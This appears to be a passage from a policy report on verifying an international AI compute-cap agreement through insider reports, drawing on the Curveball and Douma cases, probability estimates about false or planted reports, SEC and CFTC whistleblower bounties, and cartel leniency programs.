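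False reports lower these odds more than missing reports do. If every cheating company were reported, one report would still mean only a 34% chance of cheating. Halving the false reports instead, to 5% of honest companies, would raise the chance to 39%.

The figures are invented, and the real rate of false reports is unknown. Beri and Baker's sample cannot be used to estimate it because it includes only successful reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays awards for only a small fraction of the tips it receives, but a tip that earns no award may still be true.

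The calculation also fails if the reports are not independent. Two technicians who repeat the same rumor provide little more evidence than one. Planted reports are worse, because a rival that can arrange one can usually arrange two. Suppose half of the false reports come from rivals, who always send them in pairs, and the rest are independent mistakes. About 5.3% of honest companies would then be the subject of two reports, instead of 1%, and two reports would mean only a 26% chance of cheating, so the second report would add almost nothing.

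### Curveball

In early 2000, an Iraqi chemical engineer living abroad told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The engineer, known to American officials by the code name Curveball, said he had worked on the project and had been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers. The foreign service passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had circulated almost 100 reports from him by September 2001.

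The DIA saw its job as passing on reports from Curveball, an Iraqi defector, and did not try to check who he was. CIA analysts found him credible because his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories was detailed and technically sound. American contractors confirmed that the design he described would work, but this did not show that Iraq had built any such laboratories.

There were warning signs. In 2001 the foreign service reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile laboratories used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In a memorandum, the CIA took years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the laboratories were well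 hidden, and by that reasoning no inspection could have cleared Iraq.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had biological weapons and attributed their claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Nearly all the information about the laboratories came from Curveball, and the other three sources had provided one report each. The DIA had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again. Another took back his story in 2003. Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on the same four people when he made the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council six weeks before the invasion.

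Ordinary checks exposed Curveball after the war. Travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident, and his former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the project began. CIA officers finally questioned him at length in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The CIA withdrew his reports two months later. It found no evidence that any organization had directed him, and suspected he had lied to get permanent asylum.

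The asylum offer in Article X of the draft treaty would also tempt insiders to embellish their reports. One CIA officer thought Curveball had embellished his story while he needed help to resettle. An inspectorate could reduce the temptation by basing asylum on the danger a person faces rather than on how much she reveals. It could also delay asylum until it had confirmed her report, but a genuine insider might be in prison by then.

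Before the war, Iraq held many of the records that would have cleared it, but American analysts would probably have dismissed them as forgeries. Western officials had already paid little attention to Hussein Kamel's statement that the weapons were gone, even though he had far better access than Curveball. An innocent state has good reason to want independent records of its activities, because others can believe those records without trusting the state.

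### The dispute over Douma

An inspectorate's own staff may also disagree about the evidence. On April 7, 2018, during Syria's civil war, dozens of people died in Douma, a town near Damascus. Lucas (2026) writes in *Now and Then* that a government helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on an apartment block, killing 43 civilians. The Syrian government and its ally Russia said rebels had staged the scene. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets before inspectors reached the site.

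A fact-finding mission from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019). The mission considered chlorine the likely chemical and two gas cylinders at the scene a possible source. Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan, two inspectors who had worked on the investigation, objected to how it reached its conclusions.

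Henderson's engineering assessment appeared on a website in May 2019. *OPCW Forced To Pay Damages To Whistleblower* (The307), a newsletter post that takes the dissenters' side, quotes him as finding that the cylinders were "manually placed rather than being delivered by aircraft". According to a United Nations (2020) document, a former inspector also told members of the UN Security Council that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings" about whether a chemical attack had occurred. He added that he was not a whistleblower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard.

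Whelan's main complaint is about experts the OPCW consulted in June 2018. Maté, a journalist who has campaigned for the two inspectors, reports in *‘Highly Protected’* that German military toxicologists thought the victims' rapid collapse and foaming at the mouth were inconsistent with chlorine. The OPCW's final report did not mention the toxicologists. Maté quotes a legal filing in which the OPCW acknowledged leaving out information from toxicology experts.

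The OPCW argues that both men judged the evidence without having seen most of it. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which draws on interviews with 29 people, calls them Inspectors A and B. Inspector A helped at some sites but was not a member of the mission, and he did not have the witness interviews, the laboratory results or three outside experts' reports on the cylinders. Against instructions, he enlisted university professors to help with his assessment and gave them confidential files. Inspector B never left the command post in Damascus because he had not finished his field training. He raised concerns about the interim report, then agreed to it in writing, and left the OPCW in August 2018. The mission did most of its analysis over the next seven months.

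Both men refused to cooperate with this inquiry, which found too little evidence to determine who had sent the assessment to the website. According to SABC News, the OPCW's director general, Fernando Arias, said the mission left the assessment out of its report because it "pointed at possible attribution". The mission's job was to establish whether an attack had happened, not who was responsible.

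Whelan, one of the dissenters, reports in *OPCW admits it suppressed key dissenter in Douma chemical cover-up* that a tribunal of the International Labour Organization has since ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction against him and pay damages. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026) points out that the tribunal ruled on the OPCW's disciplinary procedures, not on whether his claims about Douma were true.

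The balance of evidence favors the OPCW on the attack itself. The investigative website Bellingcat and other independent experts who reviewed the leaked documents concluded that they did not undermine the final report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, which did have authority to assign blame, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. Whelan has a stronger case about the omission, which he knew of firsthand. The mission may have had good reasons to discount the toxicologists' opinion, but it could have published that opinion and explained those reasons.

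An AI inspectorate would face similar disagreements, for example over whether a strange power reading supports an insider's story. If its analysts could attach a dissent to a finding, or take it to an outside reviewer with full access to the file, they would have less reason to go to the press. Inspected parties will use any internal disagreement they learn about. In April 2020 Syria sent the OPCW a list of formal questions about its inquiry into the two inspectors and asked it to publish them (OPCW 2020).

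### Tests an inspectorate could apply

Inspectors can ask whether the source had access to what she describes, whether her details are correct, whether physical and financial records agree with her, and what a visit finds. The inspected party could interfere with each of these tests:

| Test | What the inspected party could fake | What would be harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| The source's access | Staff lists, employment records, colleagues' denials | Publications, other countries' travel records, the inspectorate's notes from earlier interviews |
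| Details in the report | Anything it can change once it learns of the report, such as job names or room numbers | Details that inspectors check before it learns of the report |
| Chip, power and purchase records | Its own logs, electricity bills and invoices | Readings from sealed meters, records that foreign suppliers hold |
| Site visit | A small site that it can empty, or the use of chips at a declared site | A building with thousands of chips and the cooling to match |

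Checking whether a source had access to what they describe would have caught Curveball, whose employer could have confirmed the date he left. But a rival could recruit a real employee to lie, and she would pass this check. Inspectors should not require access, though, because outsiders are sometimes right. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were employees of the organization involved, but one who was not, Harry Markopolos, worked out from published figures that the financier Bernard Madoff was running a fraud.

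A correct detail is strong evidence only if a liar would probably have got it wrong. Suppose an engineer reports that a supposedly idle hall began drawing full power on March 3, and a sealed meter confirms the date. If a truthful source would get this right 90% of the time and a liar 5%, the detail multiplies the odds of cheating by 18, which would raise a 24% chance to 85%. Knowing the building's address would add almost nothing, since anyone could find it on a map. Much of what the CIA could confirm in Curveball's account was of this kind, such as the locations of some buildings but not what went on inside them.

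**Records.** Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether an organization's cash flows add up and whether its claimed activities make sense. They would find it suspicious if a major AI company said it had spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. They accept that the company could forge its accounts, but think this would be harder if accountants could report the forgery. Suppliers' records are useful because data centers need many specialized parts besides chips. Power readings are weaker evidence than they look, because an operator might run hidden cables or unmetered generators, and inspectors would have to search the building to find them. Logs from the chips could be the most precise evidence, but only once researchers have made chip security harder to circumvent.

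A site visit can confirm a report by finding an undeclared cluster. A clean visit is also evidence, if inspectors are willing to change their minds. If a visit would find a real cluster 80% of the time, finding nothing should reduce a 24% suspicion to about 6%, close to the 5% before the report. The CIA memorandum on Iraq does not include such a reduction.

The inspected party may also produce its own false witnesses. Lucas reports an interview with Hassan Diab, who was 11 at the time of the Douma attack and says that Russia forced him to lie about it in 2018. He has given this account since Assad's fall, which made it both safer to give and more welcome, so inspectors would want to check it too. If a government brings ten employees to contradict one insider, all ten may be following the same instruction from their employer.

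A state could plant reports against itself. If its agents sent the inspectorate a series of alarming reports that visits then disproved, inspectors would learn to expect false reports from that country. If they came to believe that 30% of honest companies are falsely reported, instead of 10%, they would see only about a 10% chance of cheating when a genuine report arrived, and might not follow it up.

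This checking takes staff. Beri and Baker recommend giving the program enough people and money to sift reports properly, partly because future insiders will judge it by how it treats earlier ones.

### What to do while the evidence is unclear

The escalating responses that Baker and colleagues propose for inconclusive evidence have five steps:

1. **Clarification.** The inspectorate asks the party to explain. Arms control agreements have used permanent commissions of experts for this, and many anomalies have innocent causes.
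2. **Focused investigation.** Inspectors check the suspect organization, site or group of employees more intensively, for example by sampling more chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it recounts all the nuclear material at a facility, which is slow and costly. The burden gives parties a reason to keep their records in order.
3. **More intrusive checks.** Automated tests, which would normally reveal only whether a party complies, could release more information. More people could also read the party's declarations, starting with its own employees and ending, if necessary, with inspectors reading its code.
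4. **Precautionary pause.** The party switches off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
5. **Partial penalties.** The other parties impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability. This is meant to deter a party from splitting a large violation into several small, ambiguous ones.

When a meter gives a strange reading, it is sensible for inspectors to ask the party for clarification first, since the party already knows about the meter. Asking first can be a mistake after an insider report, because a question about a particular warehouse warns the party and endangers the insider. Inspectors would do better to visit the warehouse before asking questions.

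Another weakness of a pause is that it stops violations only on the clusters that inspectors know about, so a company with a hidden site would lose its legitimate work but could continue the forbidden work.

### What a false alarm costs

Pausing 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days wastes $14.4 million of computing at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues assume. If the inspectorate in the earlier example paused every company that drew one report, it would pause 30 cheating companies and 95 honest ones. The honest companies would lose about $1.4 billion, or $46 million for each violation stopped. Waiting for a second independent report would cut the loss to $7.6 million per violation stopped, but would stop only 18 violations.

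Whether the first policy is too harsh depends on how dangerous a violation is. At a 24% chance of cheating, a pause is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a real violation is more than about three times the harm of pausing an honest company (0.76 ÷ 0.24). People who think a forbidden training run could end in human extinction would pause even at a much lower probability, while those who see the cap mainly as an economic restriction would not pause at 24%. The parties would have to agree on a policy before the first report arrives, since each will want strict rules for its rival and lenient ones for itself.

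Wasted computing is probably the smaller part of the harm from a false report. An honest company could lose a month's lead over its competitors, and intrusive checks could expose its training methods. An agreement could compensate companies found innocent, but money would not restore the lead. A rival might plant reports for this reason, since a few false messages could halt a competitor for a month. Rules that allow pauses only when there is physical evidence, such as a meter reading or the result of a visit, would make planting reports much less useful.

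False alarms could also damage the agreement, because a government whose companies had faced several would have a credible reason to refuse the next inspection, even if it had since begun to cheat. The parties could make it a violation for a state to plant a report, though proving who planted it might be as hard as proving the original accusation. Punishing individuals for reports that prove wrong would be riskier, because it would deter honest insiders who are unsure of what they saw. Under Article X's good-faith rule, the inspectorate would have to show that the insider lied.

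## Paying for reports

The draft treaty that includes Article X mentions incentives for insiders but sets no payment. A bounty is money the inspectorate would pay for a report that leads to a confirmed violation. It could make up for some of what an insider loses by speaking, but it could also attract more false reports. Proposals for AI bounties usually take the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, as their model.

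### From tip to payment

Congress created the SEC's program in 2010. It works as follows:

1. Someone who knows of a securities violation sends the SEC a tip. She can stay anonymous if a lawyer files it for her.
2. Enforcement staff decide whether to investigate. To earn an award, she must have come forward before the authorities asked her about the matter, and her information must come from her own knowledge or analysis.
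3. If staff use her information in a case that ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice and she has 90 days to apply.
4. Staff recommend an award or a denial. She can contest the recommendation before the commissioners issue a final order.
5. A fund that consists of violators' penalties pays her. Awards in a case add up to 10–30% of the money the SEC collects, and if several people helped, they share that amount.

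According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), an applicant normally gets the full 30% if that comes to no more than $5 million and there is no reason to reduce her award. In larger cases, the SEC pays more for important information and continued help, and less to people who delayed reporting or took part in the violation. In the year to September 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four for participation. It may also pay more to people who first reported through their employer's internal system. An inspectorate should not copy that rule for state projects, where an internal complaint would alert the security service.

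The table shows the program's last three fiscal years. The 2024 tip count comes from Beri and Baker, and the 2024 total from Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. The 2026 figures come from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Tips | People who received awards | Total awards | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
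| 2024 | 24,980 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

In 2026 the SEC made one award for every 400 tips it received. A tipster's chance of an award is hard to work out, because most award recipients had sent their tips in earlier years and many tips have little to do with securities law. Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips in 2025. The SEC bars people who repeatedly file frivolous award claims, and did so five times that year.

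Awards also depend on how strictly the SEC enforces the law. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak 2026), an article from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, describes the agency as becoming stingier despite the higher total. Legal 500 reports that the money the SEC won in its cases fell from $17.9 billion in 2025 to $1.1 billion in 2026, so there will probably be less to share with whistleblowers in the next few years. An engineer considering a report today cannot know how strict the regulator will be when her case ends.

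### Two other American programs

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates markets such as oil futures, also pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. Its program is much smaller, with 1,697 tips and about $4.6 million in awards in fiscal 2025 (whistleblower.law, *The CFTC's 2025 Whistleblower Report*, 2026). In 2026 it has granted 15 awards worth more than $158 million (Fuson, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*, 2026), so the total can change more than thirtyfold from one year to the next.

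The CFTC has tried to make its awards more predictable. Since October, applicants with no factors counting against them can expect the full 30% on sanctions of up to about $16.7 million. According to National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026), the agency estimates that the change may cover 82% of successful claims and expects to spend less time on each.

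The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the US government, gives the insider more control. She sues the company on the government's behalf and receives 15–25% of what the government recovers if it takes over the case. If it declines, she can continue alone for a larger share. An insider whose report stalled in the draft treaty's Executive Council would have no such alternative, because no court could hear her case against a state.

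### How large a bounty should be

The economist Yehonatan Givati worked out in 2016 how large an award should be. As Beri and Baker summarize his result, the best award rises with the violator's expected gain from breaking the law, because a more profitable violation takes a greater threat to prevent. It also rises with what the reporter stands to lose by speaking, because the award has to compensate for that loss.

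Both quantities are large in AI, so Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage than the SEC's unless the sanctions are already very large.

The award must be smaller than the sanction, or the violator and the insider could profit by colluding. If a company paid a $10 million fine and the insider received $12 million, they could arrange the violation and the report and divide the extra $2 million. If the award were 30% of the fine, they would lose $7 million.

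Givati also considers false reports. If they often led to punishment, a company would expect a fine whether or not it complied, and would have less reason to comply. Beri and Baker conclude that the number of false tips matters much less than how many of them succeed. That may be right for a regulator that punishes only after an investigation, but an AI inspectorate might have to pause a developer's work while the evidence was unclear, so even a false report that eventually failed could do harm.

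Awards based on the size of a violation can also encourage insiders to wait. In the earlier example, a run that uses two and a half times its compute cap passes the cap on day 29 of 72. If the award depended on the excess, an engineer who reported the run on day 30 would earn almost nothing, and she would earn more for each day she waited. The inspectorate could avoid this by basing the award on the run's planned size, as shown in documents or configuration files, and reducing it for delay.

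### Whether bounties bring more and better reports

The best-known evidence on rewards compares industries. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the government is a major customer and employees who report fraud can often get a reward under the False Claims Act, but only 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

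Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which also found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. Participants in such experiments risk little, though, and don't have to fear a security service.

The American programs provide weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many of the whistleblowers would have reported without an award. According to Whistleblower Network News' *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*, 30% of the CFTC's open investigations involve whistleblowers. That suggests their information is useful, but not that they reported it because of the awards.

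SEC whistleblower awards fell from about $600 million in 2023 to $60 million in 2025, and advocates warned that people would stop coming forward. But Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* reports about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024, excluding two people who sent thousands each. With the same exclusion, there were about 15,000 in 2025. The fall in awards had no visible effect on the number of tips, but an effect may take longer to appear, or the best-informed insiders may have stayed away.

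Paying for reports can increase their number while making them less reliable. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, insiders report 60% of the 50 that cheat and 10% of the honest ones, so 24% of the reported companies are cheating. If a bounty raises these rates to 80% and 20%, inspectors catch 10 more violators, but the share of reported companies that are cheating falls to 17%. With 80% of cheaters reported, this share rises above 24% only if insiders report fewer than 13.3% of honest companies.

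The SEC discourages bad tips by paying only for information that leads to a successful case. But people still lose almost nothing by sending a bad tip, and tips now take less effort to write. In *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026), lawyers say that artificial intelligence is causing a surge of tips, some of which may lead to strong cases. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30–50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. An inspectorate that offered bounties would need a larger team than one that did not, or its most important reports could go unread until a training run had finished.

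### Whether money drives out conscience

Moral concern played a part in at least 87% of Beri and Baker's cases, so a bounty could do harm if it weakened that motive. Someone who would have reported out of duty may hesitate if colleagues will think she did it for the money. Beri and Baker say Wallmeier found conflicting evidence on this, but they still judge that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks.

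Two experiments on rewards for reporting had different results. In 2010, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found that rewards may be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already feel a strong moral duty to report. In a 2020 experiment by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, rewards made reporting considerably more likely and did not substantially weaken people's concern for how others would judge them. Part of the difference may arise because Feldman and Lobel asked employees what they would do, while Butler and his colleagues observed choices in a laboratory.

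The size of the project could decide whether crowding out matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten people in a project each have a 10% chance of reporting out of conscience, and a bounty halves that chance. Everyone else has a 0.5% chance, which the bounty doubles. In a project of 287 people, the bounty raises the chance of at least one report from 91% to 96%. In a project of 24 people, it lowers the chance from 67% to 48%, because the other 14 people are too few to make up for the loss. The inspectorate could limit the damage by letting insiders refuse the money or give it to charity, and by protecting them whether or not they accept it.

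### What a billion-dollar sanction would be worth

Suppose an AI company breaks a compute cap and its government fines it $1 billion. At the SEC's percentages, insiders who reported the violation would receive $100–300 million. Even $100 million is far more than most people earn in a lifetime, but few insiders could count on receiving it. The table shows how likely an award would have to be for an insider to break even, if she were the only one to report and cared only about money.

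| What she gives up | Chance needed for $100 million | Chance needed for $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million, about what Daniel Kokotajlo risked in OpenAI equity | 2% | 0.7% |
| $20 million, for example $10 million in equity and five years' pay at $2 million | 20% | 7% |
| $100 million, the signing bonus that Sam Altman said Meta offered | 100% | 33% |

The middle row is invented. Most employees would want better odds than these, since the loss comes immediately, while the award could come years later and a second reporter could claim half of it. The highest-paid researchers may not find a percentage of a fine attractive, but they are a small part of the staff. A data center technician who risks $200,000 would need only a 0.2% chance of the smaller award.

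Few AI laws allow fines that large. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, so an award of 10–30% would be $100,000–300,000, and a single maximum fine would not exceed the SEC's threshold for an award. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $1 billion for a company with revenue of $33 billion. A government that wanted bounties to work against its own companies would need much larger fines than California's.

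A $1 billion sanction would also be unusually large for an existing agency. It would nearly equal the total the SEC won across 348 cases in fiscal 2026. The largest CFTC whistleblower award so far was about $200 million, in 2021.

### When the violator is a state

These programs all depend on a government that can make the violator pay. In September 2025, the SEC granted an award to someone who had helped its staff understand a complicated case and had identified important witnesses, but the whistleblower received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money. An insider who exposed a covert state project would also receive nothing if the state refused to pay a fine and no international body could seize the money.

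#### A standing fund

The parties could instead contribute to a fund in advance, and the inspectorate could pay bounties from it regardless of what the violator did. The size of such a fund matters. Congress capped the CFTC's fund at $100 million, and the largest awards threatened to empty it. Since 2021, Congress has had to keep the program running with temporary measures, and the CFTC Office of Inspector General (2026) still lists the expiry of the program's expense account among the agency's main challenges. The fund held $212.7 million in September 2025, and the ten awards the CFTC announced on one day this September totaled more than 70% of that amount.

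A fund for AI would therefore need to hold several times its largest possible bounty. It should also separate bounties from running costs, so that one large payment does not leave the inspectorate unable to pay the people who read reports. The CFTC's rules bar it from considering the balance of its own fund when it sets an award, according to the Federal Register. An inspectorate could adopt the same rule to reassure insiders that a low balance would not reduce their bounties.

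A fixed bounty brings back the problem of collusion, because the fine no longer limits the award. Suppose the fund pays $50 million for exposing any undeclared cluster. A company hides 100 chips, worth about $3 million, and asks a friend to report them. If inspectors confiscate the chips and the company pays no other penalty, the two share about $47 million. The bounty should therefore depend on the size of the violation and stay below what the violator loses. A bounty of 20% of the chips' value would be about $600,000 for 100 chips and about $62 million for 10,000. A government would be unlikely to expose its own violation for such sums, but a company or a corrupt official might.

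The chips could also help pay for the bounty. If the agreement required a party to surrender undeclared chips, the inspectorate could sell them to a declared data center and give the insider a share. This would work against a company, or against a state that had been caught and wanted to return to compliance, but not against a defiant state, which would keep its chips.

#### Deposits

Each party could also deposit money in an account that no party controls and lose part of it if it is confirmed to have violated the agreement. If the United States and China each deposited $5 billion and the penalty for a covert training run was $1 billion, the inspectorate could pay a bounty of $100–300 million from the penalty without having to collect money from the violator. The deposits would also earn interest. The SEC's fund earned $16.2 million in fiscal 2025, about 4.5% of its balance at the start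 of the year. At that rate, $10 billion would earn $450 million a year, so the interest alone could pay for several large bounties.

One serious obstacle is where to hold the money. Since Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, China has had good reason to doubt that money abroad is safe in a crisis. Another is that someone has to decide whether a violation took place, and a state facing a $1 billion loss would fight that decision harder than an unfavorable report. A lost deposit should go to the fund rather than to the other parties, because a rival that stood to receive it would have one more reason to plant a false report.

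Even a very large deposit might be small compared with what a state hoped to gain from a covert project. That would make the deposit less effective as a punishment, but it could still fund bounties, which only need to be large enough to persuade an insider to report.

#### Residence rights

Money is of limited use to an insider who stays in the country she has exposed. A large transfer could reveal what she did, and spending it would attract attention. The inspectorate could hold the bounty abroad until she left, but if she had a one-in-four chance of ever leaving, a $50 million bounty would be worth at most $12.5 million to her.

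The right to live in another country could be worth more to an insider than a cash reward. Beri and Baker suggest that the United States give foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which are for people who give law enforcement important information. US law allows at most 250 a year, not counting family members, which would be plenty for rare reports of covert projects. Granting residence costs little and does not depend on a sanction being imposed.

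The hope of residence may have tempted Curveball to invent his story. The inspectorate could base asylum on danger alone and hold back money, permanent residence and help with finding work until inspectors had confirmed the violation.

Residence would also appeal to people in some countries more than others. A Chinese engineer might highly value the right to live in Switzerland, while an American engineer might see it as exile. China could fairly say that the scheme made defection more attractive to its citizens than to Americans. A flat cash reward has the same effect if salaries differ, because $10 million equals more years of pay in the country with lower salaries.

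### Whether the payments would look like recruiting spies

The US government already pays foreigners for information. China was among the top five foreign countries for tips to the SEC in fiscal 2025. But China's securities law bars people from giving documents about securities business to foreign parties without official approval, so a Chinese employee who earned an American award might be breaking Chinese law. The US State Department also offers up to $10 million for information on hackers who work for foreign governments, an offer those governments have good reason to see as hostile.

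A bounty from an inspectorate would differ from these offers because the state whose citizens received it had agreed to it beforehand. The agreement could make the difference visible in several ways:

- The parties would publish a fixed scale of payments, so that no official could bargain with an insider.
- The inspectorate would pay once, for a confirmed violation, and would never ask an insider to go back for more documents. Intelligence services usually want a source to stay in place.
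- Insiders would earn nothing for trade secrets or military information unrelated to the violation.
- People already in the pay of a foreign government would not qualify. Otherwise an intelligence service could send its spies to the inspectorate and let the fund reward them.

The last rule would be hard to enforce, because spies hide who employs them. The other rules would make it easier for a government that wanted to keep the agreement to explain the payments to its own security service. They would help much less if the government was cheating, because it could call any paid insider a traitor and people would be inclined to believe it. Payment would also make the insider easier to discredit, because officials could say that she had invented the violation for money. Waiting for physical evidence before paying would weaken that accusation.

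A state can also offer money for exposing the insiders who make such reports. In 2017, the Beijing security authorities began to offer up to 500,000 yuan, then about $72,000, to people who reported foreign spies. If a covert project's staff could earn such a reward by informing on one another, an engineer would have more to fear from confiding in a colleague. Even a large bounty for reporting the project might not persuade her to take that risk.

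The problem is smaller outside the two countries. A freight clerk in Singapore who notices that a shipment of chips went to an unregistered warehouse in China or the United States would not be betraying her own government by reporting it. Suppose reporting would cost her a job worth $200,000 over the next few years, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that inspectors will confirm the violation and pay. She would break even with a bounty of $2 million. Chips, cooling equipment and power systems come from suppliers in many countries, so there may be hundreds of people in her position. The inspectorate could reach them without the inspected state's cooperation, and for a small fraction of the cost of compensating a leading researcher. These workers would know much less about the project than its engineers, but an address and a shipping record may be enough to send inspectors to the right building.

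## Leniency for the first participant to confess

The people and companies that know most about a covert project have often taken part in it, so reporting it would expose them to punishment. Antitrust authorities have the same difficulty with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices or share out customers. Many authorities offer leniency programs, which let the first member to confess escape the fine while the others pay, so each member has to fear that another will confess first. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, finds such programs in 61 of the 66 jurisdictions in its competition database.

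### The American and European programs

The first American program dates from 1978 and achieved little. According to the Department of Justice's *Cornerstones of an Effective Leniency Program*, it attracted about one application a year and did not uncover a single international cartel, partly because companies could not predict how prosecutors would treat them. In August 1993 the department expanded the program. The Department of Justice's *Fighting Cartels* describes three changes:

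1. Immunity became automatic for a company that confesses before an investigation has begun and meets the program's conditions. Prosecutors can no longer refuse it.
2. A company may also obtain immunity after an investigation has begun.
3. When a company qualifies for automatic immunity, so do all directors, officers and employees who come forward with it and cooperate.

Applications then rose nearly twentyfold. The department grants leniency to only one company per cartel. A company that suspects it has broken the law can ask for a "marker", which holds its place in line while its lawyers investigate.

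The EU introduced leniency in 1996. Since February 2002 it has guaranteed full immunity from fines to the first company that provides evidence before an investigation opens. *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement* (Zhou, 2016) reports that before this change, a member had confessed ahead of the investigation in only 24% of the cartels the European Commission detected, and that the share nearly tripled afterwards. The paper also cites a study that found no significant effect, but the American and European figures suggest that companies respond much more strongly when immunity is certain.

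### When silence stops paying

Suppose two firms hide a joint project that is worth V to each. If inspectors learn of it, each firm pays a fine F unless it has confessed. Without a confession, inspectors discover the project with probability a. Each firm thinks the other will confess with probability q.

A firm that confesses gives up the project and pays no fine, so it ends up with zero. A firm that stays silent gains V if its partner also stays silent, which has probability 1 − q. It pays the fine if its partner confesses, or if its partner stays silent and inspectors find the project anyway. Silence therefore pays only if:

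(1 − q)V > (q + (1 − q)a)F

With V = 30, F = 100 and a = 0.1, a firm that fully trusts its partner expects to gain 30 and lose 10, so it stays silent. If the firm thinks its partner will confess with probability q = 1/6, its expected gain and expected fine are both 25, and at any higher q it does better to confess. Without leniency, a firm that confessed would pay the full 100, so neither firm would have much reason to expect the other to confess.

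The point at which silence stops paying depends on the numbers:

| Case | Silence stops paying when q passes |
|---|---|
| V = 30, F = 100, a = 0.1 | 17% |
| No chance of outside detection (a = 0) | 23% |
| Twice the chance of outside detection (a = 0.2) | 9% |
| Twice the fine (F = 200) | 5% |
| A project worth ten times as much (V = 300) | 74% |

More partners make silence riskier. A firm with four partners would stop trusting them at the same point if it thought each had only a 4.5% chance of confessing, because there would then be a one in six chance that at least one would confess.

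In the model, a firm that confesses is always first and pays nothing. But if both firms confess at about the same time, only one can be first. If each has an even chance of being first, a firm that confesses expects to pay 50 whenever its partner also confesses, and silence is the better choice until q reaches 29%. Confession may also bring costs that the authority cannot waive, such as lawsuits from customers. Even if a firm that confessed were always first, costs of 20 would make silence the better choice until q reached 33%.

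The model also takes q as given. If each firm is sure the other will keep quiet, both do better by keeping quiet, with or without leniency. Leniency can therefore fail when partners have good reason to trust each other, for instance because each could ruin the other by other means.

### Cartel discoveries and the supposed race

If leniency works, discoveries of cartels should jump when a program begins, because existing cartels confess, and then fall as fewer new ones form. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested this on all the indictments and similar charges that the US government filed against cartels over 20 years. Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, a background paper for the OECD, explains that discoveries rose immediately after the US reformed its leniency program and then quickly fell to their earlier level. The result held when Miller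 allowed for the state of the economy, the Justice Department's budget and the size of its fines, and it was consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence.

Suppose the department used to uncover 20 of 200 cartels a year, or 10%. If leniency doubled the rate to 20% and the department still found 20, there would be only 100 cartels. But nobody can count undiscovered cartels, and a low number of discoveries could also mean that officials had stopped looking. Lapenta describes later work by the economists Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang, who found that leniency can increase the number of cartels if it draws enough staff away from other investigations.

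Companies are also slower to confess than lawyers and officials suggest. Zhou examined 338 applications in EU cartel decisions from 1996 to 2014 and found that companies filed 54% of them after an investigation had opened. Successive applications in the same cartel came about 32 weeks apart on average. For the United States, Zhou cites an estimate that 80–90% of applications came after an investigation had begun. In those cases, leniency helped officials prove violations they already suspected but did not uncover hidden ones.

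Investigations of one cartel prompted confessions about others. Among cartels with overlapping membership, 44% of leniency applications came within six months of a raid on a different cartel that involved one of the same firms. Similarly, inspecting one joint AI project might prompt the companies involved to confess to others they were hiding.

### Cartels in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of undiscovered cartels because the researchers see every cartel that forms. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) had 390 people in Stockholm and Rome play competing firms in anonymous pairs. Each player earned 100 points per period if both charged the competitive price, and 180 if both charged the price most profitable for the pair. A player who undercut a partner charging that higher price could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20.

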